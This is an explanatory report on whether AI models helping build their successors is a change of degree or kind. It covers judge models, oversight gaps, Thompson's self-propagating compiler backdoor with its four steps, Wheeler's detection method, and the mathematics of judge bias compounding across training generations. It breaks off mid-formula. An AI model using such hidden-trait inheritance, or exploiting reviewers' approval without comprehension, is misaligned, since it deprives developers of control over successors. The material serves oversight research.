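# Whether AI-assisted model development is a change of degree or of kind

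## What is the dispute, and what would count as a difference in kind?

AI-assisted model development is the use of AI models to help build new AI models. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn to produce text and computer code from very large collections of text and can now also carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that build them use them to write code, filter training data, grade the outputs of other models and run experiments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Here, a successor model means a model whose training an earlier model helped to design, supply or judge.

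Speculation about machines that design better machines goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in the mid-1960s. Hardly anyone doubts that models now help make other models. The present, narrower dispute is over whether this is another step in the long history of engineering automation or a difference in kind. It may differ in kind because a model might pass on some of its own traits to the models it helps make, whereas a compiler or a spreadsheet does not. The answer depends on which decisions go into a model and who makes them.

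### How a model is made, and who decides what

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages that in practice overlap and repeat. For most of AI's history, people drove every stage, according to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*.

The work begins with data. Developers and data workers collect text, images and other material, clean it and format it for training. They remove duplicates and harmful content, balance topics and sources, and sometimes take out passages that contain dangerous knowledge. In doing so, they decide what the model will learn from. No one can read all of a collection this large, so people have long used rules to make these decisions. A team chooses a selection criterion, a standard for keeping or discarding items, and builds a filter to apply it, often with the help of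 workers who label examples by hand.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. Engineers choose the network's design and size and the mix of data. They also watch the run and step in when it goes wrong, which requires rules of thumb and improvised fixes, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

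Developers of ordinary software write down what the program should do, but a model's behaviour forms from the examples it is trained on, and researchers cannot yet read that behaviour from the weights with any completeness. Developers therefore steer a model from outside, through the data they give it, the outputs they reward and the tests they use to choose which version to keep. This makes who filters the data a question about control, though in most industries it would be a minor matter of workflow.

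Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure gives each output a score, called a reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects the preferences of people who have seen the model's outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check of correctness, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code works. Whoever sets the reward decides what counts as good behaviour. People used to do that directly, by judging outputs, or indirectly, by choosing the problems and writing the checks.

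A judge model, meaning any model that scores or filters material used to train or choose another model, can now take the place of the human rater. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that developers rely on it at very large scale to filter training data, train models for safety and grade solutions. An earlier model can also supply the training material itself. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so that the student learns to imitate the teacher directly.

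Researchers constantly run experiments alongside these stages. They think up a change to the training method, decide whether it deserves computing time, design a trial, run it and interpret the result. Toner and colleagues sort the tasks by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, rank ideas and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep the runs from crashing, fix bugs, and build datasets and simulated environments. The scientists make the more obvious decisions, but an engineer who builds a training environment also decides a good deal about what a model will learn in it, so the two jobs don't cleanly separate making decisions from carrying them out.

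Developers evaluate models throughout development, alternating between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. Somebody has to decide what to measure, what score is good enough and which of several trained variants goes forward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. It also notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

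The last decision is whether to release the model to outside users, with what safeguards, and whether to publish its weights or only give access through the company's own servers. Company leaders make this decision, and it gets most of the public attention, but it comes late. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use a new model in their own research before they release it, so the model may already have helped develop its successors by the time anyone outside the company has used it.

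### The two views

By July 2025, when CSET held a closed-door workshop with participants from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society, observers had split into two camps. The use of AI in AI research looked to one camp like the early stage of a self-improvement loop, in which better models build better models. The other camp considered it mundane, comparable to writing in a modern programming language instead of machine code, or keeping accounts in a spreadsheet instead of on paper.

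The second camp's position is close to what this report calls the tool view, which is that AI contributions carry out goals people have chosen and differ from earlier automation only in degree. This view is compatible with large AI contributions, because a person still wants something, asks for it and accepts or rejects the result. The opposing selection view is that models that choose data, rewards or experiments shape the traits of their successors, and that this is a difference in kind. On this view, where in the process models do the work matters more than how much of it they do.

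Both sides could cite an anecdote from the workshop. An employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which future models would train, which was far more than he could have made himself. A defender of the tool view will say that he got what he asked for, much as a programmer gets a thousand lines of machine code from ten lines of source. A defender of the selection view will ask who decided what each environment rewards, and whether the employee could have known.

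The selection view differs from the first camp's position. Workshop participants with strong opinions disagreed mainly about speed. Some expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems, while others expected slower progress that levels off earlier. Toner and colleagues describe several scenarios for automation. In one, AI handles a growing fraction of the research, the productivity boost grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and human involvement and understanding drop towards zero. In a variant, automation spreads just as widely, but discoveries come too slowly to feed further improvement, and capabilities plateau. A third scenario relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole. In the fourth, researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that only people can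 do.

All four are curves of progress over time, and the selection view takes no side among them. Someone could expect AI progress to level off next year and still think that models had begun to determine what other models are like. Someone else could expect an explosion of capability in which every model turned out exactly as its makers intended. (Participants also doubted that new evidence would decide between the camps.)

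### Pace and control

Whether development gets faster is therefore a separate question from whether people lose control over what they are building. Toner and colleagues list these as separate sources of risk. Automation may reduce the time people have to deal with the results of the research, and it may reduce their ability to understand and control it.

Chan and colleagues, who propose ways to measure the automation of AI research, also keep the two apart, and they give the second a usable definition. An actor has oversight of the research process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants. What matters is then a difference:

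oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can raise or lower both the need for oversight and the capacity to provide it. AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which its human staff would not accept. They may also come to make fewer errors than people, which would reduce the need for oversight. But they produce more code and experiments than anyone has time to review, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge that lets them notice mistakes. A doubling of research speed therefore does not show whether the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight available has grown or shrunk.

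High-level programming languages increased speed without much loss of control. In Chan and colleagues' analogy, developers using these languages write more complex software than they could in assembly, the human-readable form of machine code, and it still behaves roughly as they intend. A company's control over what it is building can also change while the pace of development stays the same. This would happen if the company replaced its human raters with a judge model that was no quicker or cheaper and had slightly different preferences.

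Pace does affect control. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece of it is too hard for an expert to understand. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as its model Claude writes it, and a company under competitive pressure would clearly be tempted to review less. The rest of this report considers speed only where it affects control in this way.

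"Control" here means the developer's control over what traits a model ends up with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for more dramatic scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A company could lose a good part of its control over a model's traits while its systems went on doing what users asked, and it might not notice for some time.

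### Three senses of "difference"

The philosopher Mortimer Adler gave "degree" and "kind" unusually exact definitions in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), and restated them some twenty years later in *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020). In the later book, he writes that two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates have none. One such property is enough, however many similarities the two things share, so a list of resemblances does not refute a claim that they differ in kind.

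Adler then divided differences in kind into superficial and radical ones. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a conference paper about the 1967 book, quotes his definition. A superficial difference in kind has a difference in degree underneath that explains it, with one thing above and the other "below a critical threshold in a continuum of degrees". Put schematically, let P be a property that comes in degrees, N a critical value of it, and Q a property that a thing either has or lacks. Then x and y differ superficially in kind if

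P(x) < N < P(y), and this explains why x has Q and y does not.

Water is Adler's own example. Cooling it from 20 to 19 degrees Celsius changes little, but cooling it from one degree above freezing to one degree below turns a liquid into a solid that can bear a person's weight. The substance is the same, and its molecules have only slowed down a little more. "Superficial" describes where such a difference comes from, so a superficial difference can still be important.

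A difference in kind is radical if no threshold in an underlying continuum adequately explains it. It arises from a factor that one side has and the other lacks entirely. Adler also recognised apparent differences in kind, which are really differences of degree. In these cases the gap is wide and nobody has found anything in between, but intermediates could exist.

The classic dispute over these terms concerns the human mind. Charles Darwin claimed in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is one of degree. Adler thought the difference was radical. His main evidence was language. He conceded that experimenters had taught chimpanzees several hundred symbols, but argued that no older chimpanzee had passed its vocabulary on to a younger one, and that the symbols stood only for things the animal had perceived. From this he inferred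 that only humans have concepts. He then argued that concepts are universal, that nothing physical is universal, and that the ability to form concepts must therefore be immaterial. Economos accepted that people have concepts but rejected the last step, because a brain can presumably think with particular instances of a universal, just as a speaker utters particular instances of a word. They disagreed mainly about whether something graded, such as the complexity of the nervous system, was enough to explain the manifest gap between human and animal behaviour.

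Three things carry over to AI development. The first is that requiring a radical difference is too strict a test. Adler hesitated to offer an example from the rest of nature because he expected someone to find a continuum beneath any case he named. In AI development, the share of code that models write, the number of outputs they grade and the portion of the data they filter all vary by degree. If only a radical difference counted, the tool view would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about laboratories from it.

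Without further conditions, almost any difference counts as a difference in kind. Economos complained that on Adler's definition a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and that every physical object differs radically from every other by its position in space and time. By that standard, defenders of the selection view could establish it by naming any property that earlier tools lacked, and there are many. So someone has to say in advance which properties matter.

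The size of a change is weak evidence that it is a change in kind. Claude's share of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. That increase is very large, but the share passed through every value in between, so it is a difference in degree unless something else also changed.

### The working test

In this report, a change in how models are made is a change of kind if it breaks an assumption that developers' control depends on. Otherwise it is a change of degree, however large or fast. A superficial difference in kind, in Adler's sense, is enough, because an assumption can hold for a long time while some quantity gradually increases, and then fail.

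Programmers who adopted compilers, which translate high-level languages into machine code, stopped reading the machine's instructions. They kept control because it had always depended on the instructions matching what they meant, not on reading them. By this test the compiler was a change of degree, because compilers have preserved that match well enough. Chan and colleagues note that compiler bugs are rare, though they can be subtle.

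Human approval of AI-written work is a harder case. A company that says people remain in charge because a person signs off on each change assumes that the person understands the change. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They point out that work AI "leads" is usually described as work that a human supervises, corrects and approves, and that this description does not require the human to understand the work. If reviewers understand a little less each month as the volume grows, their approval may eventually no longer stop anything, even though each step was small, as with the cooling water.

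Developers also rely on the assumptions that a judge model applies only the criterion they gave it, that their tests would reveal unintended traits, and that a safety method that worked on the last model will work on the next. Each assumption can hold at one stage of development and fail at another, so a single laboratory could see a change of degree in how it writes code and a change of kind in how it chooses its training data.

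## Why do some researchers see AI as one more engineering tool?

The tool view is strongest as a claim about the whole cycle of development, from the first instruction to the final acceptance. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. People fix the goal, meaning what the new model should be able to do and how it should behave.
2. The AI system finds a method of reaching the goal.
3. People check the result against the goal and discard it if it falls short.
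4. Whoever fixes the goal and can discard the result decides what gets built, whatever happens in between.
5. So control stays where it was before the AI system arrived.

The conclusion would still follow if a company handed over 99% of the labour to AI. The argument depends mostly on its third step. A check catches only what it measures, so the argument also assumes that every property of the result that people care about appears either in their stated goal or in the check they run. Engineers have relied on that assumption for decades, often while using tools that help build the tools that replace them.

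### Three precedents

A compiler turns the source code people write into an executable, a file of machine instructions. Programmers wrote the standard compiler for the language C in C, so they need the current compiler to produce the next one. The compiler chooses the machine instructions, but programmers still write the source, which specifies exactly what the program should do.

They also have a routine check, which Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a doctoral dissertation in computer science, calls the compiler bootstrap test. Let c(s, b) be the executable that results from compiling source s with compiler b. Starting from some older compiler, the programmer compiles the same source three times, each time with the latest result:

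m0 = c(s, old), m1 = c(s, m0), m2 = c(s, m1)

If everything works, m1 and m2 are identical. A mismatch reveals an error somewhere, and the test finds many accidental ones.

Chip-design software has a similar history. Engineers describe in a specialised language what a circuit should do, and the software turns the description into logic gates, places them on the silicon and routes the wires. It runs on processors that earlier design software helped lay out. No engineer could place billions of transistors by hand, or explain why each wire runs where it does. But engineers still write the description, set the limits on power, area and speed, and decide whether to manufacture the chip. They also simulate the design, use other programs to check that the gates are logically equivalent to the description, and test the finished chips.

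The third precedent, automated search over model architectures, is closest to the present dispute because it also produces a trained model. A program proposes designs for a neural network, trains each one, measures its accuracy on examples held back from training, and uses the scores to propose better designs. People delegate more to this program than to a compiler, since it also decides which designs to keep. They still choose the range of designs it may consider, the training data and the formula for the score.

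Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, used this precedent in a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026. Narayanan (2026) points out in *What will be left for us to work on?* that if a company announces that its AI system has built its own successor, this may mean only that a language model proposed many changes to the architecture or the data pipeline, and that software tested them and kept the ones that worked. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search". Hyperparameters are the settings, such as a network's size, that a developer fixes before training. Researchers have long automated such choices with systems known as AutoML, without anyone calling those systems superintelligent.

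The comparison with older systems holds as long as a person chose the score and it stays fixed. Anyone can recompute accuracy on held-back examples, for instance. But if a judge model decides which changes to the data pipeline "worked", the company has also handed over part of the scoring, which the older systems left to people. Even a fixed score doesn't measure everything, and two networks with the same accuracy can behave quite differently on inputs that nobody tested.

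### AI as "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the best-known recent defence of AI as a tool. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and rejects the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. Their claim that people stay in control is therefore partly a recommendation, which people might not follow.

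Critics noticed that the original essay said little about AI systems that improve themselves. In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. In a later keynote, Narayanan gave the example of new medical treatments, where the slow part is often clinical trials that need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, which gives institutions many opportunities to intervene.

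The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, thinks this misses the main issue. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's list of limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

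Narayanan has since become more open to such a loop but has not changed his view of its consequences. In 2025 he and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but in the 2026 keynote he calls it achievable in the laboratory. He distinguishes it from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none of the four implies any other. He expects near-term self-improvement mainly to improve what a program can verify, such as a model's speed and efficiency. He expects creativity and judgement to improve more slowly because they are much harder to score, though he describes his account of AI creativity as hypotheses that need testing.

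Most of this case is about how AI affects the economy and society once people use it, so it doesn't settle whether a judge model shapes the traits of its successor. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety doesn't settle this either. They maintain that control without alignment is possible and doesn't seem particularly hard. This means keeping a system within bounds even if its goals don't match what people want. If they are right, a company could safely contain a model without having chosen its traits.

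### Two models that keep people central

Two of the four scenarios that Toner and colleagues describe keep people closely involved as automation spreads. In the Amdahl's-law model, AI takes over activities such as writing code and running experiments, but not devising whole research programmes or operating data centres. Let p be the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and k the factor by which it speeds up that share. The speed-up of the whole is

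S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

One of eight AI researchers interviewed by the research organisation Epoch AI in 2024 said that a model able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of the researcher's time (Owen, 2024, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*). If the model did that part ten times faster, the work as a whole would go about 2.2 times faster, since 1/(0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.17. Even if it did that part instantly, the speed-up would be only 2.5 times. A tenfold speed-up requires automating at least 90% of the work, however fast the machine is. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's job to begin with, which would cap the speed-up from automating them at 1.5 times.

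The estimate of 60% predates current coding agents, and p can rise. People who expect rapid progress think it will keep rising, because faster research will soon overcome the remaining bottlenecks. Others reply that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to describe and assess, so quick progress on them is weak evidence of quick progress on the rest.

Amdahl's law is also limited as a guide to control, because it concerns time, and a task's influence over a model's traits need not be proportional to how long the task takes. Owen's interviewees described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and engineering as slow, even for senior people. A company could therefore automate most of the hours and leave the direction of research with its staff, as the tool view expects. It could also let AI decide what to reward, a decision that might take an afternoon, and see almost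 no change in S.

Toner and colleagues call the other scenario the expanding-pie model. In this model, progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work, and research may move very fast with people still at the centre. They suggest that one sign of this would be researchers at AI companies continuing to take on new kinds of tasks that are hard to automate.

Narayanan expects AI research to follow the same pattern as software engineering. Since machine code, each new programming technology has made programmers several times more productive, and employment in software engineering has grown by a factor of something like 10,000, because there was so much more software to write. In AI research, he expects effort to move from building systems to evaluating them. He compares this to boats. Rowers moved and steered the boat, but engines took over the moving, and steering became a set of specialised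 jobs. In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he predicts that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely, and that people will keep the tasks that no one can, including working out what to do next.

This part of Narayanan's case bears most directly on successor models, and it is closer to the selection view than one might expect. In the keynote he warns researchers against automating peer review, in which experts decide which papers deserve publication. He says this would "give up control over the direction of progress to AI systems". He therefore thinks control lies in judging results, much as the selection view does. The open disagreement is over whether people will keep doing the judging. Narayanan calls evaluation very resistant to automation, yet judge models already do some of it. Both can be true if models grade single items and people still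 decide what the grades should measure. Whether that amounts to control is a question about approval and comprehension, which the precedents alone can't answer.

### A compiler with a hidden trait

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained how compilers can fail, even though they look like the safest of the three precedents. He began with the old programming puzzle of writing a program that outputs an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material, which the copy will also contain.

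He then describes a harmless case of inheritance. C programmers write certain special characters as codes that start with a backslash, such as \n for a new line. Suppose a programmer wants to add \v for the vertical tab. The existing compiler doesn't recognise \v and would reject it in the compiler's own source, so the programmer writes 11, the number for a vertical tab in the standard character table, then compiles the source and installs the result. The new compiler accepts \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 with \v. The number no longer appears in that part of the source, but every later version of the compiler still turns \v into 11 because each executable passes the value on to the next.

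The hostile version takes four steps.

1. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the source of the Unix login program and deliberately mistranslated it. The resulting login program accepted the user's own password and also one that Thompson had chosen.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second piece of code. It recognised the source of the compiler itself and, using the self-copying trick, inserted both pieces into the new executable.
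3. He compiled the altered source once with the normal compiler, and installed the result as the official version.
4. He deleted both pieces from the source.

The source was now clean. But whenever someone compiled it with the installed compiler, the executable detected what it was compiling and put both pieces back. New versions also contained the two pieces, as long as people built them with a compiler that already did.

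Thompson really did this at Bell Labs. According to Wheeler, he also altered the disassembler, a program that displays machine instructions in readable form, to hide the change, and the colleagues he tried it on never detected it. But the programmer thaliaarchi writes in *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, that someone noticed the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself and rebuilt it from assembly code, which accidentally stopped the hidden code from being passed on. If that is right, a small bug in the hidden code exposed it, rather than anyone's review.

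The users of this compiler had followed the first three steps of the tool view's argument. They had a precise goal in the form of source code, and they could read every line of it. They had checked the source, but the trait was in the executable. Running the compiler on test programs would almost certainly not have revealed it, because the hidden code acted only on two particular inputs. The bootstrap test would not have revealed it either, since m1 and m2 can match when both contain the same hidden code.

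### How a second compiler exposes it

Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code you did not totally create yourself. Others looked for ways around this, but most of the obvious ones fail. Recompiling everything from clean source fails if the compiler itself is corrupted. Comparing an executable with its source by hand is impractical for anything as large as a modern compiler. Compiling the source with a second compiler and comparing the two executables also fails, because even uncorrupted compilers will produce different instructions from the same source, and in general no procedure can decide whether two different executables do the same thing.

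Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, avoids that last problem by compiling twice. It needs a second compiler, which he calls the trusted compiler, T. Let A be the suspect executable and s its supposed source. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the procedure is

stage 1 = c(s, T)

stage 2 = c(s, stage 1)

and the tester then compares stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

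Stage 1 and A will usually look different, since different compilers produced them. If A is honest, though, they do the same thing, because both behave as s specifies. Two compilers that behave identically must give identical output for the same source. So compiling s with stage 1 should reproduce A exactly. If A contains Thompson's additions, stage 2 will lack them, because they are not in s and T had no reason to insert them, and the two files will differ. (If an older compiler with different source produced A, the tester compiles that older source first.)

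T can be slow and produce inefficient code, provided that it translates this one source correctly. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt the original compiler and every second compiler that anyone might use in the test. Wheeler supplied a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and one that contained deliberate malicious code. The method worked on GCC only after many failed attempts. He lists several practical obstacles, including compilers that don't give the same output every time, timestamps inside files, and the difficulty of finding an alternative compiler. A match establishes only that the executable corresponds to its source, so people still have to read the source to find out whether it is harmless.

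### What carries over to trained models

Inheritance through tools is not new. In a 1974 security study of the Multics operating system, Paul Karger and Roger Schell described a compiler that could maintain its own hidden trap door. Defenders of the selection view therefore need more than the fact that a tool passes something on to its successor. Thompson's compiler does meet the test of breaking an assumption that control depends on, in this case that the executable matches the source. Wheeler's method let engineers check that assumption again without giving up the use of compilers to build compilers. This is good evidence for the tool view in the long run. It is also evidence against the short version of that view's argument, because a clear goal and careful review were not enough until someone found a way to check the executable itself.

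That check relied on resources that developers of trained models may not have, including an exact specification. For Wheeler, an executable corresponds to its source only if it always behaves as the source specifies. A developer can write down principles for a model, but no text settles what the model should do in every case, so the developer has nothing equally exact to compare the model with.

The check also relied on repeatability, but two training runs with the same recipe rarely give identical weights, because the starting values and the order of the data vary by chance. A tester could still imitate Wheeler by training two successors, each with a different judge model, and comparing them. The successors would differ even if both judges were faultless, so the tester would have to decide from their behaviour whether the differences mattered. Diverse double-compiling was designed to avoid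 that kind of comparison.

An independent check is also harder to obtain for a judge model than for a compiler. Another team can write a second compiler from the published definition of the language, but a second judge model may have learned from much of the same web text as the first, or from the first model's outputs. Two judges with the same bias would agree with each other, so comparing them would not reveal the bias.

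In both of Thompson's cases, a person put the trait in the compiler, by typing 11 or by writing the hidden code, and so knew what to look for. A developer who worries about what a judge model has passed on may not know which trait to look for.

These difficulties affect some kinds of AI-assisted work more than others. If a model rewrites training software to run faster, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, much as chip designers check a circuit's gates against its design description. But if a model picks which million examples its successor will learn from, engineers usually have no reference selection to compare its choice with.

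## How could choosing data, rewards and experiments let a model shape its successors?

Defenders of the selection view start from a loop that resembles plant breeding. A judge model scores many variants of something, such as candidate answers, documents or trained models, and keeps some of them. A developer then trains the next model on what the judge kept, so the next model produces more of it. That model is usually the most capable one available, so the developer makes it the new judge, and the loop repeats.

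A model could shape its successors through this loop without planning to. Its scores as a judge only have to differ slightly, and always in the same direction, from the selection criterion that people wrote down. One round of filtering with such a judge does little harm, but each later round starts with material that earlier rounds have already biased.

Defenders of the tool view will point out that people still write the criterion. A judge that applied only that criterion would just be a fast filter, so the dispute is about judge bias, the part of the judge's preference that doesn't come from the criterion. How much of this bias ends up in later models depends on how strong it is, how many rounds it acts for, and how much of the training material still comes from people.

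### Why data might matter more than algorithms

Quintin Pope, summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, set out an early version of the argument in *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, a research agenda from the time of GPT-4. He expects the most capable model at any time to shape the training of the next, which then shapes the training of the one after. Developers can improve a model through its training algorithm, which includes the network's architecture, or through its data. The agenda tentatively rates improvement through data as riskier, for three reasons:

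- A model gets most of its behaviour from its data, while changes to the algorithm are mostly "value neutral". An older type of network may be worse at learning from examples in a prompt, but nobody expects it to be more hostile to users.
- Language models could already do simple data curation about as well as people, though they were far from human level at AI research.
- Existing alignment methods would probably survive a new architecture. A developer who replaced a model's attention mechanism could presumably still train it with human feedback, after some annoying adjustments.

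The point about research ability is out of date, since AI now writes most new code at the largest laboratories. The point about where behaviour comes from still matters most, but it needs an amendment. Pope counts loss functions, the formulas that training is designed to minimise, as part of the algorithm. A reward is also a formula, but it is hardly value neutral. An architecture isn't neutral either if a judge model picked it out of fifty because it rated the resulting model's way of talking highest. The test should be whether a choice applies a standard that can favour one trait over another.

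Pope gives an example of how a bias might compound. A model trained on human text has a slight bias against some demographic group. Its developers ask it to clean up the training data for its successor, partly by removing factually implausible texts. The model rates favourable texts about the group as a little less plausible than hostile ones, so it removes more of them. The successor learns from the cleaned data, ends up more biased than the first model, and cleans the data for the next one. The bias grows even though the developers asked only for plausible text. Pope thinks the same could happen with factual beliefs, political attitudes and writing style, and suggests that an early ChatGPT model's habit of writing poetry in a single style may have been an example.

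### The mathematics of curated retraining

In a simple case, a user of the image generator Midjourney types a prompt, receives four pictures and enlarges the best one. Researchers collected in a dataset called JourneyDB pictures that users had enlarged, and other developers can train on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) modeled this process mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model of curated retraining, each generation trains on outputs that a judge has picked from the previous generation.

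Let p(t)(x) be the probability that generation t produces the output x, and let r(x) be the judge's score for it. In each round the model produces K candidates, and the judge picks one of them with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)). The developer then trains the next generation to imitate the picked outputs. When K is very large, this gives

p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

where E[exp(r)] is the average of exp(r) over the outputs of generation t, and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying the rule t times gives

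p(t)(x) ∝ p(0)(x) · exp(t·r(x))

An output that scores one point higher than another becomes about 2.7 times more common relative to it after one generation, and about 22,000 times after ten. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r), where r is an output's score, rises until the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs.

The process is slower with fewer candidates. When the judge compares K candidates, no output can become more than K times as likely in one generation, and a small difference in score has roughly (K − 1)/K of its full effect. That is about half with two candidates and three quarters with four.

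Now split the score into the intended criterion c and the judge bias b, so that r = c + b. After t generations the original distribution carries the weight

exp(t·c) · exp(t·b)

The judge's bias compounds at the same rate as the trait the developer wants, so running more rounds to strengthen that trait also strengthens the bias.

Random mistakes don't build up like this. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the model to judges whose scores fluctuate, as when raters differ in taste. When each pick is made from many candidates, fluctuations with the same distribution for every output cancel out of the formula, so a thousand raters who disagree at random select much as one steady rater would. A single judge model's consistent bias doesn't cancel out, even if the model makes fewer mistakes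 than any of the raters.

Ferbach and colleagues tested their model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an image generator on 50,000 of these photographs. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, and they used a separate image classifier to select 2,500 of them for retraining it. In one run, they scored each image by the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever that answer was. That rule favours no class as written, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the generator's output became more and more lopsided, a small and harmless case of judge bias.

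Human judges can do the same thing. Ferbach and colleagues note that the raters behind one well-known image dataset came mostly from Western, educated and rich societies, and under the formula, repeated selection would amplify their shared tastes. Unlike a human, a model judge may have been trained on outputs that an earlier judge picked. The exponent t·b then becomes the sum b(1) + b(2) + … + b(t), whose terms can grow.

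*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes the distortion caused by a fixed, biased evaluator from "evaluator drift", in which the criteria change. It warns that developers who revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier may reinforce its blind spots. Judge models are known to favour their own outputs, and according to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), this preference grows when a model trains on its own scores. Some researchers now build such loops on purpose. In *RecurSE* (2026), a judge model learns from rewards that a synchronised copy of itself assigns to its reasoning, and these rewards use no human labels.

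### Rewards and experiments

Reinforcement learning tilts the distribution in the same way. Developers who use human feedback usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

p(x) ∝ p(0)(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Ferbach and colleagues point out that this matches t rounds of curated retraining when β = 1/t. A single run with β = 0.1 therefore amplifies a biased reward as much as ten such rounds would, if training reaches its optimum, which real training may not. A "generation" in the formula need not be a new product, because one period of post-training can be equivalent to many generations.

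The formula also applies to whole models when a model chooses among experiments. Suppose a judge model compares twenty trained variants and favours those with a higher overall score R. Then exp(R) weights the variants just as exp(r) weights single outputs. Chance affects the selection more with twenty variants than with a million documents. The winning variant also passes on all its other traits, including those that no test measured.

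*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives a working example with groups of language models. The current generation attempts new tasks, and an automatic check accepts or rejects each output. Candidate successors start from the current weights and train mainly on accepted outputs. The experimenters then rank the candidates and promote one only if its gain passes a threshold (1.645 standard errors in the planning tasks).

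That experiment checks outputs differently for each set of tasks. For planning tasks, a simulator tests whether the plan works, and for the card game Hanabi, the game supplies the score. For a third set, HiddenBench, an output must match the answer that at least three of four instances of the original model give when they have all the facts. If those instances share a mistake, the loop rewards it. A simulator can have errors too, but it doesn't inherit them from the model it is checking.

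### How much human data is enough?

The discussion so far assumes that each generation learns only from its predecessor's outputs, but in practice developers mix in material from people. The human share, h, is the fraction of each generation's training signal that comes from people rather than from a model's output or judgement.

This example and its numbers are invented for illustration. Some of a model's answers recommend one particular programming language where several would do equally well. The human-written criterion is neutral about this, but the judge slightly favours such answers (b = 0.2). Between two otherwise equal answers, it would pick the one recommending that language about 55 times out of 100.

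Without human data, the odds that an answer has the trait grow by a factor of exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 each generation. If 10% of answers have it at the start, about 45% do after ten generations and 86% after twenty.

Now suppose that people supply a share h of each generation's data, and that none of this human material has the trait. If s(t) is the share of answers with the trait in generation t, Zhao and colleagues' update rule for mixed data becomes

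s(t+1) = (1 − h) · s(t) · exp(b) / (1 + s(t) · (exp(b) − 1))

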